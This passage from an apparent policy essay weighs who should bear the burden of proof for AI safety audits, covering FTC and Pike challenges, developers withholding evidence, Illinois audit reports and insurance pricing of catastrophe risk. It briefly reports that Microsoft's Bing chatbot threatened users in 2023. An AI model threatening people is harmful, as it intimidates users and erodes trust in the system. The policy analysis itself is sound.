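A serious objection to these results is that they depend so much on who has the burden of proof. Nobody has measured how likely a catastrophe is or how much an audit would reduce that likelihood. Without that evidence, the FTC would lose its unfairness case and a company would lose its *Pike* challenge, so the audit would look unjustified in one court and lawful in another on the same facts.

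The companies also control much of the evidence. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a full report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, and that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that could be used against them in court. Even an outsider with good access may be unable to share what it learns. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers, which may well be true, but readers still cannot weigh that evidence themselves.

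As in the log-retention example, the companies hold the evidence, which is a reason to put more of the burden of proof on them, at least for facts such as how often safeguards fail. That reason does not apply to the probability of an unprecedented disaster, which the companies do not know either.

Casper and colleagues offer a better reply by distinguishing limits on what developers may do with AI from requirements about how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they consider it a reason to adopt duties such as outside assessments, which cost less and produce the missing evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, disagrees and thinks governments should first understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Waiting is a problem because companies hold much of the information about those added risks.

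The figures above mostly support the distinction, since a three-month delay needs a probability of disaster about 200 times higher than an audit does to be justified. But anyone could use the same reasoning to defend an endless series of reports. Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about cost partly by noting that the major developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on their list, but several large developers had not promised independent audits.

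A state could narrow the dispute by deciding in advance what the audits must show. Illinois requires companies to publish their auditors' reports, with redactions, so anyone could count the material deviations. Ten companies would produce thirty reports in three years. If none of the thirty contained a material deviation, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent per audit, at 95 per cent confidence. Each fix would have to be worth at least $50 million for the audits to pay for themselves through the lapses they found. If half of the reports contained one, $10 million would be enough. Legislators could use either result to replace one of the guesses in the calculation, though neither would show how likely a catastrophe is.

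Insurers could estimate the probability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer, which its customers own. Trout works at a company that underwrites AI risks. If the insurer charged $20 million a year for $1 billion of cover, the price would imply a yearly probability of at most about 2 per cent, and the insurer would lose money if that figure was too low. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced cover to win customers. No insurer could pay out $13 trillion, however, so a premium would reveal little about the loss that matters most in the break-even calculation.
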